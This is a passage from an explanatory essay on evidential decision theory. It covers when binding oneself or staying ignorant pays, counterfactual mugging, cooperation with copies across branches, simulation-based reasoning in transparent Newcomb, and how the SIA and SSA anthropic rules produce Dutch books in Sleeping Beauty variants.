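| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, Up is obviously best. After tails, an EDT agent reasons that if it chooses Up, the demon will have predicted Up after either result, so he will learn nothing from its choice and will guess at random. That is worth 34. If it chooses Down, the demon will have predicted that too and will correctly guess tails, which is worth 44, so the agent chooses Down. But then choosing Up after heads reveals the result to the demon, so the agent gets only 40 after heads and averages 42 overall. An agent that always chose Up would average 127, so binding itself to Up before the toss is worth 85 to an EDT agent.

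In this example the agent learns only how a coin landed, and its choice is no evidence about that. It loses because what it would choose after tails affects what the demon can work out after heads. Free information can lower an agent's expected payoff only if the agent's policy is evidence about what it will learn or, as here, if what it would do after one message affects what happens after another.

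### Binding or staying ignorant

An agent that foresees such a loss could bind itself or avoid receiving the information. At the ballpark, for example, it could wear earplugs, and it would then choose to bet on the Yankees without being bound to. Avoiding information can help even an agent that cannot bind itself, because it only affects the agent's beliefs and doesn't require changing its decision rule.

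Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe *Optional Newcomb*. It is ordinary Newcomb, except that the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box before the agent chooses, unless the agent pays them $1. An EDT agent knows that it will take both boxes if it learns what is in the opaque one, and that the predictor will probably have foreseen this. If it stays ignorant, it will take one box and probably find a million dollars there, so it pays. They note that the agent would rather keep the dollar and commit to taking one box, but the problem doesn't offer that option.

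An ignorant agent has to do the same thing whatever the facts are, so it can do no better than the best policy that ignores the information. An agent that can bind itself to any policy can choose that one or a policy that uses the information. Leaving aside what each option takes to carry out, binding is therefore always worth at least as much as ignorance, and the two are worth the same when the best policy prescribes the same act whatever the agent learns. This assumes that the predictor treats an ignorant agent like one that has bound itself to the same act.

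| Case | Worth of binding | Worth of ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Termite letter, perfect predictor | $990 | $990 |
| Yankees and Red Sox, per game | $1.40 | $1.40 |
| Weatherson's coin | 85 | 85 |
| Transparent Newcomb, box filled for agents that leave the small box whatever they see | $979,000 | $979,000 |
| Transparent Newcomb, box filled for agents that leave the small box on seeing the large one full | $979,010 | $979,000 |

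In the last row, the best policy is the conformist's, which a blindfolded agent can't follow because it can't see whether the large box is full.

Binding is also better than avoiding the letter when the information has some other use. An agent that has bound itself to refuse gets the termite letter only if it has termites, so the letter is a free, perfectly accurate inspection. If early warning let the agent prevent $50,000 of the damage, the warning would be worth $500 on average, given the 1% chance of termites. An agent that had arranged never to see the letter would give this up. It would also have to avoid learning that the letter had come, because even if it left the envelope unopened, that knowledge would make it want to pay.

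Costs can reverse the ranking. Earplugs may be cheaper than an enforceable contract, and in the first four rows of the table the cheaper remedy is better.

### The charge of playing the ostrich

David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", because it has people act to get good news even when this does nothing to improve their situation. Optional Newcomb may seem to be an example, but Isaacs and Levinstein think it is a fairly mild one, because paying the dollar stops the agent from later making a choice that it now considers bad. They constructed a different case to show that EDT agents will also pay for ignorance that does them no good.

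John's captors toss a fair coin and will free him if it lands heads or torture him if it lands tails. First they keep him in a cell for two rounds. In each round a light flashes, green for heads or red for tails, and it matches the coin 90% of the time. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the light so that any later flash will be red too. His captors erase his memory after each decision, and he is certain he will decide the same way every time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

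If John is someone who doesn't pay, the red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he is someone who pays, this may be the second round, and he may have rigged the light himself in the first, so red is weaker evidence of tails. In a variant designed to avoid a dispute about how to update when you don't know what time it is, the chance of torture given that he pays is about 86.7%. An EDT agent would pay a dollar for that difference, although the coin has already landed and no later decision depends on what he learns.

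They compare this to a company that warns you of each coming migraine and, for a fee, also sends false alarms so that each warning is less alarming. An EDT agent wouldn't buy the false alarms in advance, since it would have just as many migraines. But on receiving a warning, it would be glad to learn that it *had* bought them. John likewise pays now because paying is evidence that he paid before.

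Ahmed would reserve the word "ostrich-like" for theories that would have people manipulate their beliefs directly, such as by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that EDT doesn't recommend such pills. They think XOR blackmail also supports Lewis's charge, but less strongly than John's case, because it needs an exotic predictor, whereas John only has to predict himself.

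As in the other cases, John benefits from binding himself in advance. Before the first flash, his chance of torture is 50% whether or not he is disposed to pay. Someone disposed to pay sees red 1.09 times on average and pays $1 each time, so an EDT agent in John's position would pay up to $1.09 beforehand to make sure he refused.

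## Counterfactual mugging and what binding adds to cooperation with copies

In the earlier cases, an agent that binds itself usually ends up with money, such as the million dollars in transparent Newcomb or its winnings at the ballpark. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that has to act on its commitment always pays money it could have kept by breaking the commitment, and gets nothing in return.

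### Omega's coin

Omega tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. In *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009), where the problem first appeared in this form, Omega is completely honest, can work out what the agent would have done, and will never make the agent another offer.

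Suppose the agent learns about the game before the toss. If it stays unbound, it will refuse on tails. Omega knows this and gives it nothing on heads, so staying unbound is worth $0. If the agent binds itself to pay, then

V(bind) = 0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × (−$100) = $4,950

The agent would therefore pay up to $4,950 for the commitment. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which the agent loses $1,000 if it refuses to pay Omega. This works like the escrow deposit in transparent Newcomb, and any penalty above $100 would be enough.

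Once the coin has landed tails, an unbound agent loses $100 by paying and nothing by refusing. It could receive the $10,000 only if the coin had landed heads, which now has probability zero. The agent therefore keeps its money, and it would also turn down Nesov's contract if offered it at this point. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* likewise says that EDT and CDT refuse to pay, while updateless decision theory pays. In Nesov's story, the agent hears about the game only after the toss, and Nesov asks whether it should pay anyway, but the $4,950 doesn't depend on the answer.

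Omega doesn't have to be perfect. If it predicts correctly with probability p, binding is worth

½ × [(2p − 1) × $10,000 − $100]

This is positive whenever p is above 50.5%.

As with Schwarz's vengeful demon, though, the agent may meet someone who rewards the opposite disposition. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let q be the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega. Binding is then worth (1 − q) × $4,950 − q × $10,000, which is positive if q is below about 33%. Restricting the commitment to Omega's exact offer doesn't help, because No-mega rewards agents who would have refused that same offer.

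### Nothing in return

In counterfactual mugging, every time the agent has to pay, it knows that the coin landed tails and that it will get no reward. The closest case in transparent Newcomb is the unlucky one-boxer who finds the large box empty and still leaves the thousand dollars, but one-boxers rarely find the box empty.

Another reader proposed a more ordinary version. While you are out, a sweepstakes company comes to your house selling its last two tickets for $100 each, one of which will win $10,000. Your neighbour Bob buys one for you with his own money. It loses, and he asks you for the $100. The ticket had an expected value of $5,000 when he bought it, and some readers thought you should obviously pay him back.

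Others pointed out that the case with Bob is easier because he is your friend, you want him to do you similar favours in future, and he might have given you the winnings even if you would never have repaid him. Nesov's version removes all of these features. Omega won't return, and it would have paid on heads only if the agent would have paid on tails.

This makes counterfactual mugging the hardest of the cases for an unbound EDT agent. In a prisoner's dilemma, the copy can return the agent's cooperation, but here paying benefits only the agent that would have seen heads. Whether EDT can get any of the $4,950 without binding depends on whether that other agent exists and whether the paying agent cares about it.

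### When both outcomes happen

Suppose the universe is so large that it contains many exact counterparts of the agent, each facing its own Omega and its own coin. About half see heads and the rest see tails. Something similar could happen if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true. On that interpretation, every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality, so a coin toss that depended on such an event would land heads in some branches and tails in others.

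A world in the EDT formula includes all these places and branches. The agent already expected some of its counterparts to see heads and others tails. When it sees tails, it learns which group it is in, but it doesn't rule out the other group.

If the agent pays, this is evidence that its counterparts who saw tails also pay, and that the Omegas dealing with those who saw heads predicted that they would pay on tails. About one counterpart gains $10,000 for each one that loses $100, so each pair gains $9,900 in total, or $4,950 per agent. If the agent refuses, the total is zero. An agent that cares equally about all its counterparts therefore pays after seeing tails, even if it never bound itself. Binding would gain this agent nothing, so any fee for it would be wasted.

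An agent that cares only about its own branch refuses to pay. Even if it is certain that a counterpart gets $10,000 if it pays, it doesn't value that money, so paying is still worth −$100 to it. An agent that cares about everyone also refuses if only one branch exists and the coin landed tails in it, because then nobody gets the $10,000.

| After the agent sees tails | Pay | Refuse | Worth of binding before the toss |
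|---|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes happen, and it cares equally about both | $4,950 per agent | $0 | $0 |
| Both outcomes happen, and it now cares only about its own branch | −$100 | $0 | $4,950 |
| Only tails happened | −$100 | $0 | $4,950 |

The second row assumes that the agent cared equally about both of its successors before the branches split.

Equal concern is more than the agent needs. Let m be the probability that a counterpart who saw heads exists, and let w be how much the agent values a dollar in that counterpart's hands compared with a dollar in its own. Let r be how much the agent's paying raises the probability that the counterpart gets the reward. Taking one counterpart for each agent that pays, an unbound EDT agent pays if

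m × w × r × $10,000 > $100

So the product of m, w and r only has to exceed 1%. An agent that is sure about the counterpart and the prediction will pay if it cares 2% as much about the counterpart as about itself. The threshold is this low mostly because Nesov made the reward a hundred times the price. If the reward were $150, binding before the toss would still be worth an expected $25, but the product would have to exceed two thirds for an unbound agent to pay.

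In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld argues for cooperating across a large world. He builds on what Douglas Hofstadter calls *superrationality*, the idea of cooperating with similar opponents in a prisoner's dilemma. He adds that modern physics suggests we live in a large universe or multiverse. If we care about what happens in civilizations elsewhere, taking their inhabitants' values into account makes it more likely that they do the same for ours.

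This supports two assumptions that the large-world answer to the mugging needs, that counterparts exist and that an agent's choice can be evidence about what distant agents do. But the participants in Oesterheld's scheme all get something back. The agent that pays Omega gets nothing back, so it has reason to pay only if it values its counterpart getting the $10,000. This is easy for an agent that would give the money to charity, since its counterpart would spend it just as well, but harder for one that wants to buy itself a car.

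Nesov added a postscript to block the branching version. The coin is deterministic and gives the same result in nearly all branches. Suppose it lands heads in only 0.1% of them. An agent that weighs branches by their share of the total then values paying at

0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100 = −$89.90

It refuses, as it would whenever fewer than about 1% of branches came up heads. Before the toss, however, it gave each result a probability of one half of being the one that occurs in nearly all branches, so binding was still worth $4,950. A multiverse therefore lets EDT do without binding only if both results are common enough in it. Distant counterparts with different coins could still give the agent a reason to pay, unless the thought experiment excludes them too.

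### A change in what the agent cares about

In the second row of the table, the agent knows everything relevant about the world both before and after the toss. The toss changes only whom it cares about. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks this is the best way to understand much of the difference between updateful and updateless agents.

Christiano imagines thinking, at seven in the morning, that a bell has a 50% chance of ringing at eight. At that point, he would be indifferent about which possible version of himself stubs his toe, the one who hears the bell or the one who doesn't. Once he has heard it, he would much rather the other version stubbed his toe.

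Christiano changes the example to address the objection that his preferences are the same and he has only learned which Paul is real. At seven, someone makes two copies of him and sends them to different cities, and the bell rings in only one city. Before the copying, he knows that both copies will exist and he cares about both. After eight, each copy cares mostly about itself. Christiano concludes that either his preferences have changed or they were always about "the real me" and those words now mean something different. He considers the difference between these descriptions semantic.

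He compares this to a creature whose goals change every midnight. On Monday, when it wants to create beauty, it would like to stop the change, but on Tuesday, when it wants to create joy, it has no special reason to return to Monday's projects. An agent that stops caring about the heads outcome when it sees tails is in much the same position. Binding itself to pay makes it act as though it still gave heads and tails equal weight.

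Some minds might care about people in worlds that could have existed, and others might not. Christiano doesn't think rationality requires either. This matters for the third row of the table, where an agent will pay without a commitment only if it still cares about a world it knows isn't actual.

A comment on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes an agent that expects its future self to be updateful or to have *indexical* values, which depend on the agent's own position, such as special concern for "me" or "this branch". The agent doesn't want to settle on a policy now, because its future self will have more computing power and may be better at finding a good one. The commenter recommends that the agent instead make itself updateless and drop its indexical values.

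If both outcomes of the coin flip happen, an agent without indexical values will pay in counterfactual mugging even if it keeps updating, because it cares about its counterpart. If only tails happened, there is no counterpart to care about, so the agent must also be updateless to pay.

### Trades between future selves

In a comment on Christiano's essay, one reader objected that fixing the values of one's future selves looks like brainwashing other people into agreement. Christiano agreed that an agent should generally respect its successors' values, but thought transparent Newcomb was an unusually clear exception. He wrote that one's present values in that case are "a reasonable compromise amongst the different possible future versions of yourself", and that keeping them carries out trades that benefit all those versions. More generally, he thinks that if an agent's preferences are about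 to become either A or B at random, it is worth paying to have them become a suitable mixture of the two.

Lukas Finnveden, another researcher who writes about EDT, partly disagreed. He argued that when a trade would benefit both sides, future selves who follow EDT are probably similar enough for their correlated choices to bring it about without binding. He thought binding mainly changes which future selves are likely to exist and moves value in one direction, from selves that are well placed to help to selves that are well placed to receive help. The present self decides how to weigh their interests, and some of them predictably lose. Finnveden still thought binding was a good idea, but he attributed only a small part of its benefit to trades that everyone gains from.

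Counterfactual mugging fits Christiano's description of a compromise. The agent's values before the toss give each outcome a weight of one half, and by those weights paying is clearly right. It is less natural to call the result a trade, because the self that sees tails gives up $100 so that the self that sees heads gets $10,000, and receives nothing in return. Both selves can agree to this only before either knows which one it is.

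Counterfactual mugging becomes a real trade when Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then gives the agent $10,000 if it would also have paid after the opposite result. An agent that pays in both cases always gains $9,900, and one that refuses in both always gets nothing.

Now suppose the coin lands heads, there are no other branches, and the agent cares only about itself. It can still treat its choice as evidence about what it would have done on tails, because it would have reasoned in the same way. If the two choices match with probability p, then

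V(pay) = $10,000p − $100

V(refuse) = $10,000(1 − p)

An EDT agent pays if p is above 50.5%. It doesn't need to bind itself or care about anyone else to do so, as Finnveden's argument predicts. The exception is an agent that is already certain what it would have done on tails. It learns nothing new by paying, so it keeps the $100, and binding itself before the toss could still help.

Christiano's example of the changeable creature has a similar limit. He suggested that the Tuesday creature might repay the Monday creature for its help, since the Monday creature could have predicted the repayment. When a reader questioned whether this reasoning would work for an ordinary EDT agent that already knew how helpful the Monday creature had been, Christiano agreed that it wouldn't. It works only for updateless agents, or for agents unsure whether they exist only in someone's imagination.

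### When the mugging repeats

An agent that pays can also get something back if the game repeats. According to the LessWrong Wiki, Yudkowsky argued that one should pay if Omega keeps returning. An EDT agent can reach this conclusion without binding itself, because paying today is evidence that it will pay next time, and hence that Omega will reward it if the next coin lands heads. Suppose the agent's choices always match and each round has a constant chance c of being followed by another. Paying today costs $100 and brings at least c × $4,950 in expected future winnings, so paying is worthwhile for any c above about 2%.

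This reasoning fails if the agent knows how many rounds there will be. If there are ten, it has nothing further to gain from paying on tails in the last, so it refuses. If it can foresee this in the ninth, paying then is no evidence that it will pay in the tenth, so it refuses again. The same argument applies to each earlier round, and an unbound agent that carries it back to the first round expects to win nothing.

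An agent that bound itself before the first toss to pay in every round would expect to win $49,500. It would lose money overall only if all ten coins landed tails, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. A single heads would put it at least $9,100 ahead.

Almost every possible future self gains from this commitment, yet correlated choice doesn't produce it, which counts in Christiano's favour. Finnveden's argument requires future selves to be similar enough that one self's choice is evidence about another's, and the self in the last round is in a different position from the others. If the number of rounds is uncertain, this difference disappears and the agent can cooperate with its later selves without binding itself.

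### Which selves exist and which selves gain

Comparing the original one-off mugging with transparent Newcomb can test the rest of Finnveden's account. In the table's version of transparent Newcomb, the predictor is right 99% of the time and fills the large box if it predicts that the agent would leave the small one whatever the agent sees. "Bound" means bound to leave the small box in transparent Newcomb, or to pay Omega in the mugging.

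| Future self | Probability if unbound | Probability if bound | Payoff if unbound | Payoff if bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the large box full | 1% | 99% | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Sees the large box empty | 99% | 1% | $1,000 | $0 |
| Sees heads | 50% | 50% | $0 | $10,000 |
| Sees tails | 50% | 50% | $0 | −$100 |

In transparent Newcomb, binding makes *both* future selves $1,000 poorer. The agent gains only because the self that sees a full box becomes 98 percentage points more likely to exist. That increase is worth $980,000, and subtracting the $1,000 that either self would give up leaves the familiar $979,000. Finnveden doubts that the future selves will necessarily care about having been made more likely to exist. If they don't, binding is hard to see as a trade among them, even though the agent has excellent reason to do it.

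In the mugging, binding doesn't affect the coin, so each future self is exactly as likely as before. The whole expected gain of $4,950 comes from taking $100 from one to give $10,000 to the other. Finnveden added that any change in the agent's present actions will give its future selves somewhat different memories, so one could say that binding always changes which selves exist, with an agent that remembers signing Nesov's contract replacing one that doesn't. But this difference in memory contributes nothing to the gain.

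So neither standard case requires a trade that benefits both future selves. This fits Finnveden's account better than Christiano's and explains why an EDT agent that already cooperates with copies still has so much to gain by binding itself.

A transfer of value does require the present agent to decide how much each future self's money matters. The $4,950 figure weights every dollar equally. An agent would decline a free commitment only if it cared more than a hundred times as much about a dollar on tails as about one on heads. A poor agent might also decline. If its utility is the logarithm of its wealth, it binds itself only if it starts with more than about $101, because with less, paying Omega would leave it almost nothing to live on.

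How an agent binds itself can also affect its other cooperation. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden argues that an EDT agent would choose a successor that tries to benefit those with whom the agent was correlated at the time of the change. The successor doesn't cooperate in the same way through correlations that arise later. A contract that covers only Omega's coin avoids this problem, because the agent still follows EDT everywhere else. It pays on tails and can still cooperate with a copy made next week.

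## Reaching the same choices through beliefs about where one is

In transparent Newcomb, an EDT agent that sees a full large box takes both boxes because it thinks it already knows what the large box contains. But the predictor may have made its forecast by running a detailed simulation of the agent looking at a full box. In that case, the agent can't tell whether it is the real agent or the simulated one, since both see the same thing. If it is the simulated one, its choice determines what the real agent will find in the large box.

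Cooper and colleagues list several writers who have used this idea to argue that a CDT agent should take one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent gives equal credence to being real and being simulated. Taking one box then has an even chance of putting $1,000,000 in the real agent's box and an even chance of costing the real agent $1,000, for an expected gain of $499,500. An EDT agent takes one box in the ordinary problem without this argument, but needs it to do so in the transparent one.

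### Seeing a full box inside a simulation

Suppose the predictor fills the large box if it forecasts that the agent, seeing the large box full, would leave the small one. In 98% of cases it simulates the agent in front of a full box and acts on the result. In the other 2% it tosses a fair coin to decide whether to fill the large box. Its forecasts are then right 99% of the time, as before.

The agent sees a full box and wants the real agent to end up with as much money as possible. If it leaves the small box, the real agent also sees a full box, leaves the small one and gets $1,000,000. If it takes both, there are 98 chances in 99 that it is the simulation, and the real agent will then find the large box empty and get $1,000. In the remaining case it is real and the coin filled the box. So

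V(leave the small box) = $1,000,000

V(take both) = 98/99 × $1,000 + 1/99 × $1,001,000 = $11,101

EDT therefore leaves the small box. If the agent instead sees an empty box, it knows that it is real, because this predictor only simulates the agent seeing a full box, so it takes the $1,000. This is already the best policy available, so binding adds nothing here, although it was worth $979,010 against a predictor that used some other method.

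The agent doesn't have to be confident that the predictor uses simulation. Suppose the agent gives this probability z and otherwise expects an equally accurate predictor that simulates nobody. An agent that takes both boxes rarely sees a full box in reality, but it sees one every time the predictor simulates it. Taking both boxes after seeing a full one is therefore strong evidence of being in a simulation, and EDT favours leaving the small box whenever z is above about 1 in 100,000.

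The choices this argument supports also depend on the predictor's rule. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing an *empty* large box, it will simulate just that situation. An agent that sees an empty box then leaves the thousand dollars, and one that sees a full box knows it is real and takes both. This is the rebel's policy, the one the agent would have bound itself to.

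### What the argument depends on

A predictor might base its prediction on the agent's DNA or on what the agent's friends say. The agent then could not be a simulation, so an agent that sees a full box knows it is real and takes both. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction anyway, on the grounds that anything certain to act exactly as the agent does should be treated as a copy of it. This is a big step, because a prediction could be just the word "both" on a slip of paper, and it is hard to see how an agent looking at two boxes could suspect that it is that word.

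Even if the predictor does simulate the agent, the agent leaves the small box only if its credence that it is the simulation, given that it takes both boxes, is above 0.1%. That threshold is low, but an agent that can hear traffic outside and knows the simulations are silent doesn't meet it. The simulated agent must have all the real one's evidence, including the apparent memory of walking into the room.

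Concern for the real agent's money matters most in counterfactual mugging. Suppose that if the coin lands heads, Omega simulates the agent being told that it landed tails. An agent that hears "tails" is then equally likely to be a real agent facing a real loss and a simulation whose answer earns the real agent $10,000. If it cares about the real agent in both cases, paying is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

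This is the same as the value of binding before the toss, so the agent pays even though it never bound itself. If it cares only about money that it will hold itself, the reward does not count, because a simulation never collects anything. Paying is then worth −$50, so the agent refuses.

A selfish EDT agent that sees a full box still makes the right choice. If it leaves the small box, it has about an even chance of being real and keeping $1,000,000. If it takes both, it is almost certainly a simulation and will get nothing. It leaves the small box because doing so is evidence that it is real. A selfish CDT agent treats whether it is real as already settled, so it takes both.

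The agent also needs a view about why anyone would be simulating it. Schwarz's vengeful demon, who rewards people disposed to take both boxes, could also use simulations to discover that disposition. If the agent is sure it is a simulation, leaving the small box gains the real agent $999,000 if the predictor is running the simulation and loses the real agent $1,000,000 if the demon is. So to favor leaving the small box, it has to think the predictor is at least slightly more likely than the demon to be running it.

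### Two ways of counting oneself

In the example with the boxes, the agent makes the same choice however it divides its credence among worlds with different numbers of simulations. In other cases the choice depends on how it divides its credence, so the argument is more complicated than the example suggests. Rules for dividing credence in such cases are called *anthropic* update rules, and they specify what to infer about the world from the fact that "I observe x". Let n(w) be the number of observers in world w who observe x, counting one person at two different times as two observers.

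- The *self-indication assumption* (SIA) makes the new probability of w proportional to P(w) × n(w). Worlds with more observers in the agent's position get more weight.
- The *self-sampling assumption with a minimal reference class* (minimal SSA, for short) makes it proportional to P(w) if n(w) is at least one, and zero otherwise. It only rules out worlds in which nobody observes x.

The usual test case is *Sleeping Beauty*, which the philosopher Adam Elga brought to wide attention in 2000. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she has no memory of Monday. The question is how likely she should think heads is when she wakes.

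SIA gives 1/3, since there are two wakings after tails and one after heads. Minimal SSA gives 1/2, since she was going to wake at least once either way. People who defend these answers call themselves thirders and halfers.

### Beauty's bets

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that someone would accept one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. Rachael Briggs (2010) constructed one for EDT agents who use SIA, and DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* discusses it. Beauty can take one bet on Sunday and another each time she wakes. The small amount ε serves only to make each bet strictly attractive.

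| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | wins 15 + 2ε | loses 15 − ε |
| Waking bet, each time | loses 20 − ε | wins 5 + ε |
| Total if she takes every bet | loses 5 − 3ε | loses 5 − 3ε |

On Sunday, heads and tails are equally likely, so the Sunday bet is worth 3ε/2 and she takes it. When she wakes, SIA gives tails a probability of 2/3. As an EDT agent she also treats her choice as evidence that she does the same at any other waking, so she expects to win the tails payment twice:

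V(waking bet) = ⅓ × (−20 + ε) + ⅔ × 2 × (5 + ε) = 5ε/3

She takes this bet too. If ε is 10 cents, she has accepted bets that looked to be worth 15 and 17 cents and is certain to lose $4.70.

On Sunday she can foresee all of this. By her Sunday beliefs, the waking bet is worth ½ × (−20 + ε) + ½ × 2 × (5 + ε), or −5 + 3ε/2, so the best policy is to take only the Sunday bet. Committing to that policy is worth $4.85 to her. DiGiovanni stresses this point because an EDT agent who uses SIA thus avoids the sure loss if she gets the chance to commit.

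If Beauty uses minimal SSA, she values the waking bet at −5 + 3ε/2 when she wakes, as she did on Sunday. So she turns it down and gains nothing by binding herself.

The trouble comes from combining SIA with EDT, which counts the number of wakings after tails twice, once in her belief and again in her assumption that she always chooses alike. A smaller example in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows the same double counting without a sure loss. Suppose "Left" pays 5 after heads, and "Right" pays 2 at each of the two wakings after tails. Beforehand, Left has the higher expected payoff, 2.5 compared with 2. On waking, an EDT agent who uses SIA values Left at 5/3 and Right at ⅔ × 2 × 2, or 8/3, so she chooses Right.

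CDT agents have the reverse problem. They don't treat today's choice as evidence about tomorrow's, so a CDT halfer never counts the second waking. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) describes a Dutch book against halfers that Christopher Hitchcock (2004) found. On Sunday Beauty pays 15 for a ticket worth 30 on tails, and at each waking she pays 10 for a ticket worth 20 on heads. She loses 5 either way. An EDT halfer avoids this sure loss because she sees that the waking tickets would lose her 20 after tails and gain her only 10 after heads. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) uses this to defend the halfer's answer, arguing that CDT is the wrong theory for Beauty's problem.

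### Double counting with a predictor or a calculator

The termite letter shows how the two rules differ when a predictor simulates the agent. Suppose the predictor is never wrong and always simulates the agent reading the letter before deciding whether to send it. An agent reading the letter may be the simulation, so minimal SSA rules out no possibilities. The expected loss is then $10,990 from paying and $10,000 from refusing, the same as before the letter came. The agent therefore refuses, and it gains nothing by binding itself in advance.

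SIA gives double weight to worlds in which a real letter follows the simulated one, because two instances of the agent read the letter there. If the agent pays, those worlds are the ones without termites, so the chance of termites falls to about 0.5% and the expected loss is $6,020. If it refuses, those worlds are the ones with termites, so the chance rises to about 2% and the expected loss is $19,802. The agent therefore pays, even though it accounts for the possibility that it is a simulation, and it would still have paid up to $990 beforehand to bind itself to refusing.

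Christiano found that double counting doesn't require worlds with different numbers of people. In his example, an agent gives a mathematical statement X a 50% chance of being true and then consults a calculator that is right 99% of the time. The calculator displays "true." It seems obvious that the agent should bet as though X were 99% likely.

Suppose, however, that the universe contains N copies of the agent, each with its own calculator and the same question, and that the agent cares about their total winnings. Someone offers every copy whose calculator shows "true" a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. If X is true, 0.99N copies take the bet. If X is false, only 0.01N do. An EDT agent that has already raised its credence in X to 99% calculates

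0.99 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01N × $1,000 = $0.88N

and accepts. It is prepared to bet at odds of up to 9,801 to 1, when 99 to 1 seems right. If it starts from its original 50% instead, it gets

0.5 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.5 × 0.01N × $1,000 = −$4.505N

and refuses. So before looking at the calculator, the agent would pay about $4.50 per copy to bind itself and its copies to refuse.

Christiano concludes that an EDT agent shouldn't update its beliefs before calculating. The calculation already accounts for the calculator by adding up results over the copies that saw the same display. Minimal SSA gives the intended answer here because copies somewhere see "true" whether or not X is true, so the display rules out no worlds. The example depends on the agent's values. An agent that cared only about its own winnings would count one bet in each world, and updating to 99% would give it the right odds.

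SIA can also lead an EDT agent to create copies of itself for the sake of the evidence. Suppose the agent has $10 for charity and could instead buy a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. It can also make 1,000 copies of itself in its present state of mind, and it considers buying the ticket and making the copies if it wins. By SIA, an agent with this plan is already 91% likely to be in a world where the ticket wins, since nearly all the minds in its present state would exist there. It therefore values the plan at $91 and prefers it to giving the $10 away. At an earlier moment, which the copies won't share, it would have valued the plan at $1 and paid up to $9 to prevent it. DiGiovanni finds such behaviour counterintuitive but no worse in kind than paying for the termite letter.

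### When ruling out worlds is enough

Minimal SSA agreed with the agent's earlier preferences in the last few cases for a general reason. Suppose that whether anyone observes x doesn't depend on what the agent would do on observing it. Minimal SSA drops the worlds in which nobody observes x, which contribute the same amount to the value of every option. It then scales up the remaining probabilities by a single factor, which is the same for every option. Neither step can change which option is best. SIA can change it, because it scales up the probabilities of some worlds more than others.

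Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed this into a formal result in 2022. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) restates it for games in which a player forgets things. An *information set* is a group of decision points that the player can't tell apart. If a strategy is ex ante optimal, an EDT agent that updates by the counterpart of minimal SSA won't want to depart from it at any information set. If the game has only one information set, whatever this agent chooses is ex ante optimal.

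DiGiovanni states two conditions for the result. The instances that act as the agent does must be exactly those with the same evidence, and the agent must care about their payoffs as much as its own. A predictor that works from DNA breaks the first condition, because its forecast depends on the agent's choice even though nothing in the predictor shares the agent's evidence. Whether anyone sees a full box then depends on what the agent would do if it saw one. This is why minimal SSA alone doesn't help in ordinary versions of transparent Newcomb or counterfactual mugging, but does help when a simulation is added.

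With more than one information set, the agent can also get stuck with a worse strategy. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, the player gets 5 for choosing L, then R, then X, and 1 for choosing R immediately and then Y. It can't tell its first choice between L and R from its second. The best strategy is to choose L or R with equal probability and then X, which averages 5/4. But if the player expects to choose Y at the end, R is best at the start, and if it expects to choose R at the start, Y is best at the end. An EDT agent can therefore settle for 1, and it would gain 1/4 on average by binding itself to the better strategy.

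This can happen in transparent Newcomb as well. Suppose the predictor fills the large box only for agents that would leave the small one whatever they see, and it checks by running two simulations, one with the large box full and one with it empty. If the agent is sure that it would take both boxes on seeing the large one empty, then leaving the small box on seeing the large one full can't get the real box filled. So it has reason to take both in that case too, which gives it the same reason to take both when the large box is empty. Such an agent still gains $979,000 by binding itself.

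The reasoner could avoid this by treating its choice in front of the full box as evidence about what it would do in front of the empty one. But the theorem doesn't cover evidence of that kind, and relying on such evidence can lead to a sure loss.

### White rooms and black rooms

In Conitzer's variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty always wakes twice, on Monday and Tuesday, in a room whose colour she can see. One coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. As in the original problem, she forgets Monday before she wakes on Tuesday.

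On Sunday she can pay 20 for a ticket worth 42 if the second coin gives grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a ticket worth 33 if that coin gives the opposite colour. If it gives grey, she buys one ticket of each kind for 44 in total and gets back 42. If it gives the opposite colour, she buys the Sunday ticket and two of the others for 68 in total and gets back 66, so she loses 2 either way.

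She buys the Sunday ticket because its expected payout is 21. She then wakes in a white room. Three of the four possible coin results include exactly one waking in a white room, and the fourth includes none. Under both SIA and minimal SSA, each of those three therefore has a probability of 1/3, and "opposite" has a probability of 2/3.

Black and white play the same role in the experiment, so buying a ticket in the white room is strong evidence that she also buys one in the black room. If the second coin gave the opposite colour, she gains 9 twice. If it gave grey, she loses 24 once:

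⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = 4

She buys, although on Sunday she valued buying in both rooms at ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −3. She is misled because she has ruled out the result in which Monday's room is black and Tuesday's is grey, the only one in which buying in a black room loses her money. Her choice is still evidence about what she does in black rooms, but she now considers only the black rooms where buying makes money. A CDT agent refuses because it ignores black rooms and values a 24-unit ticket at 22.

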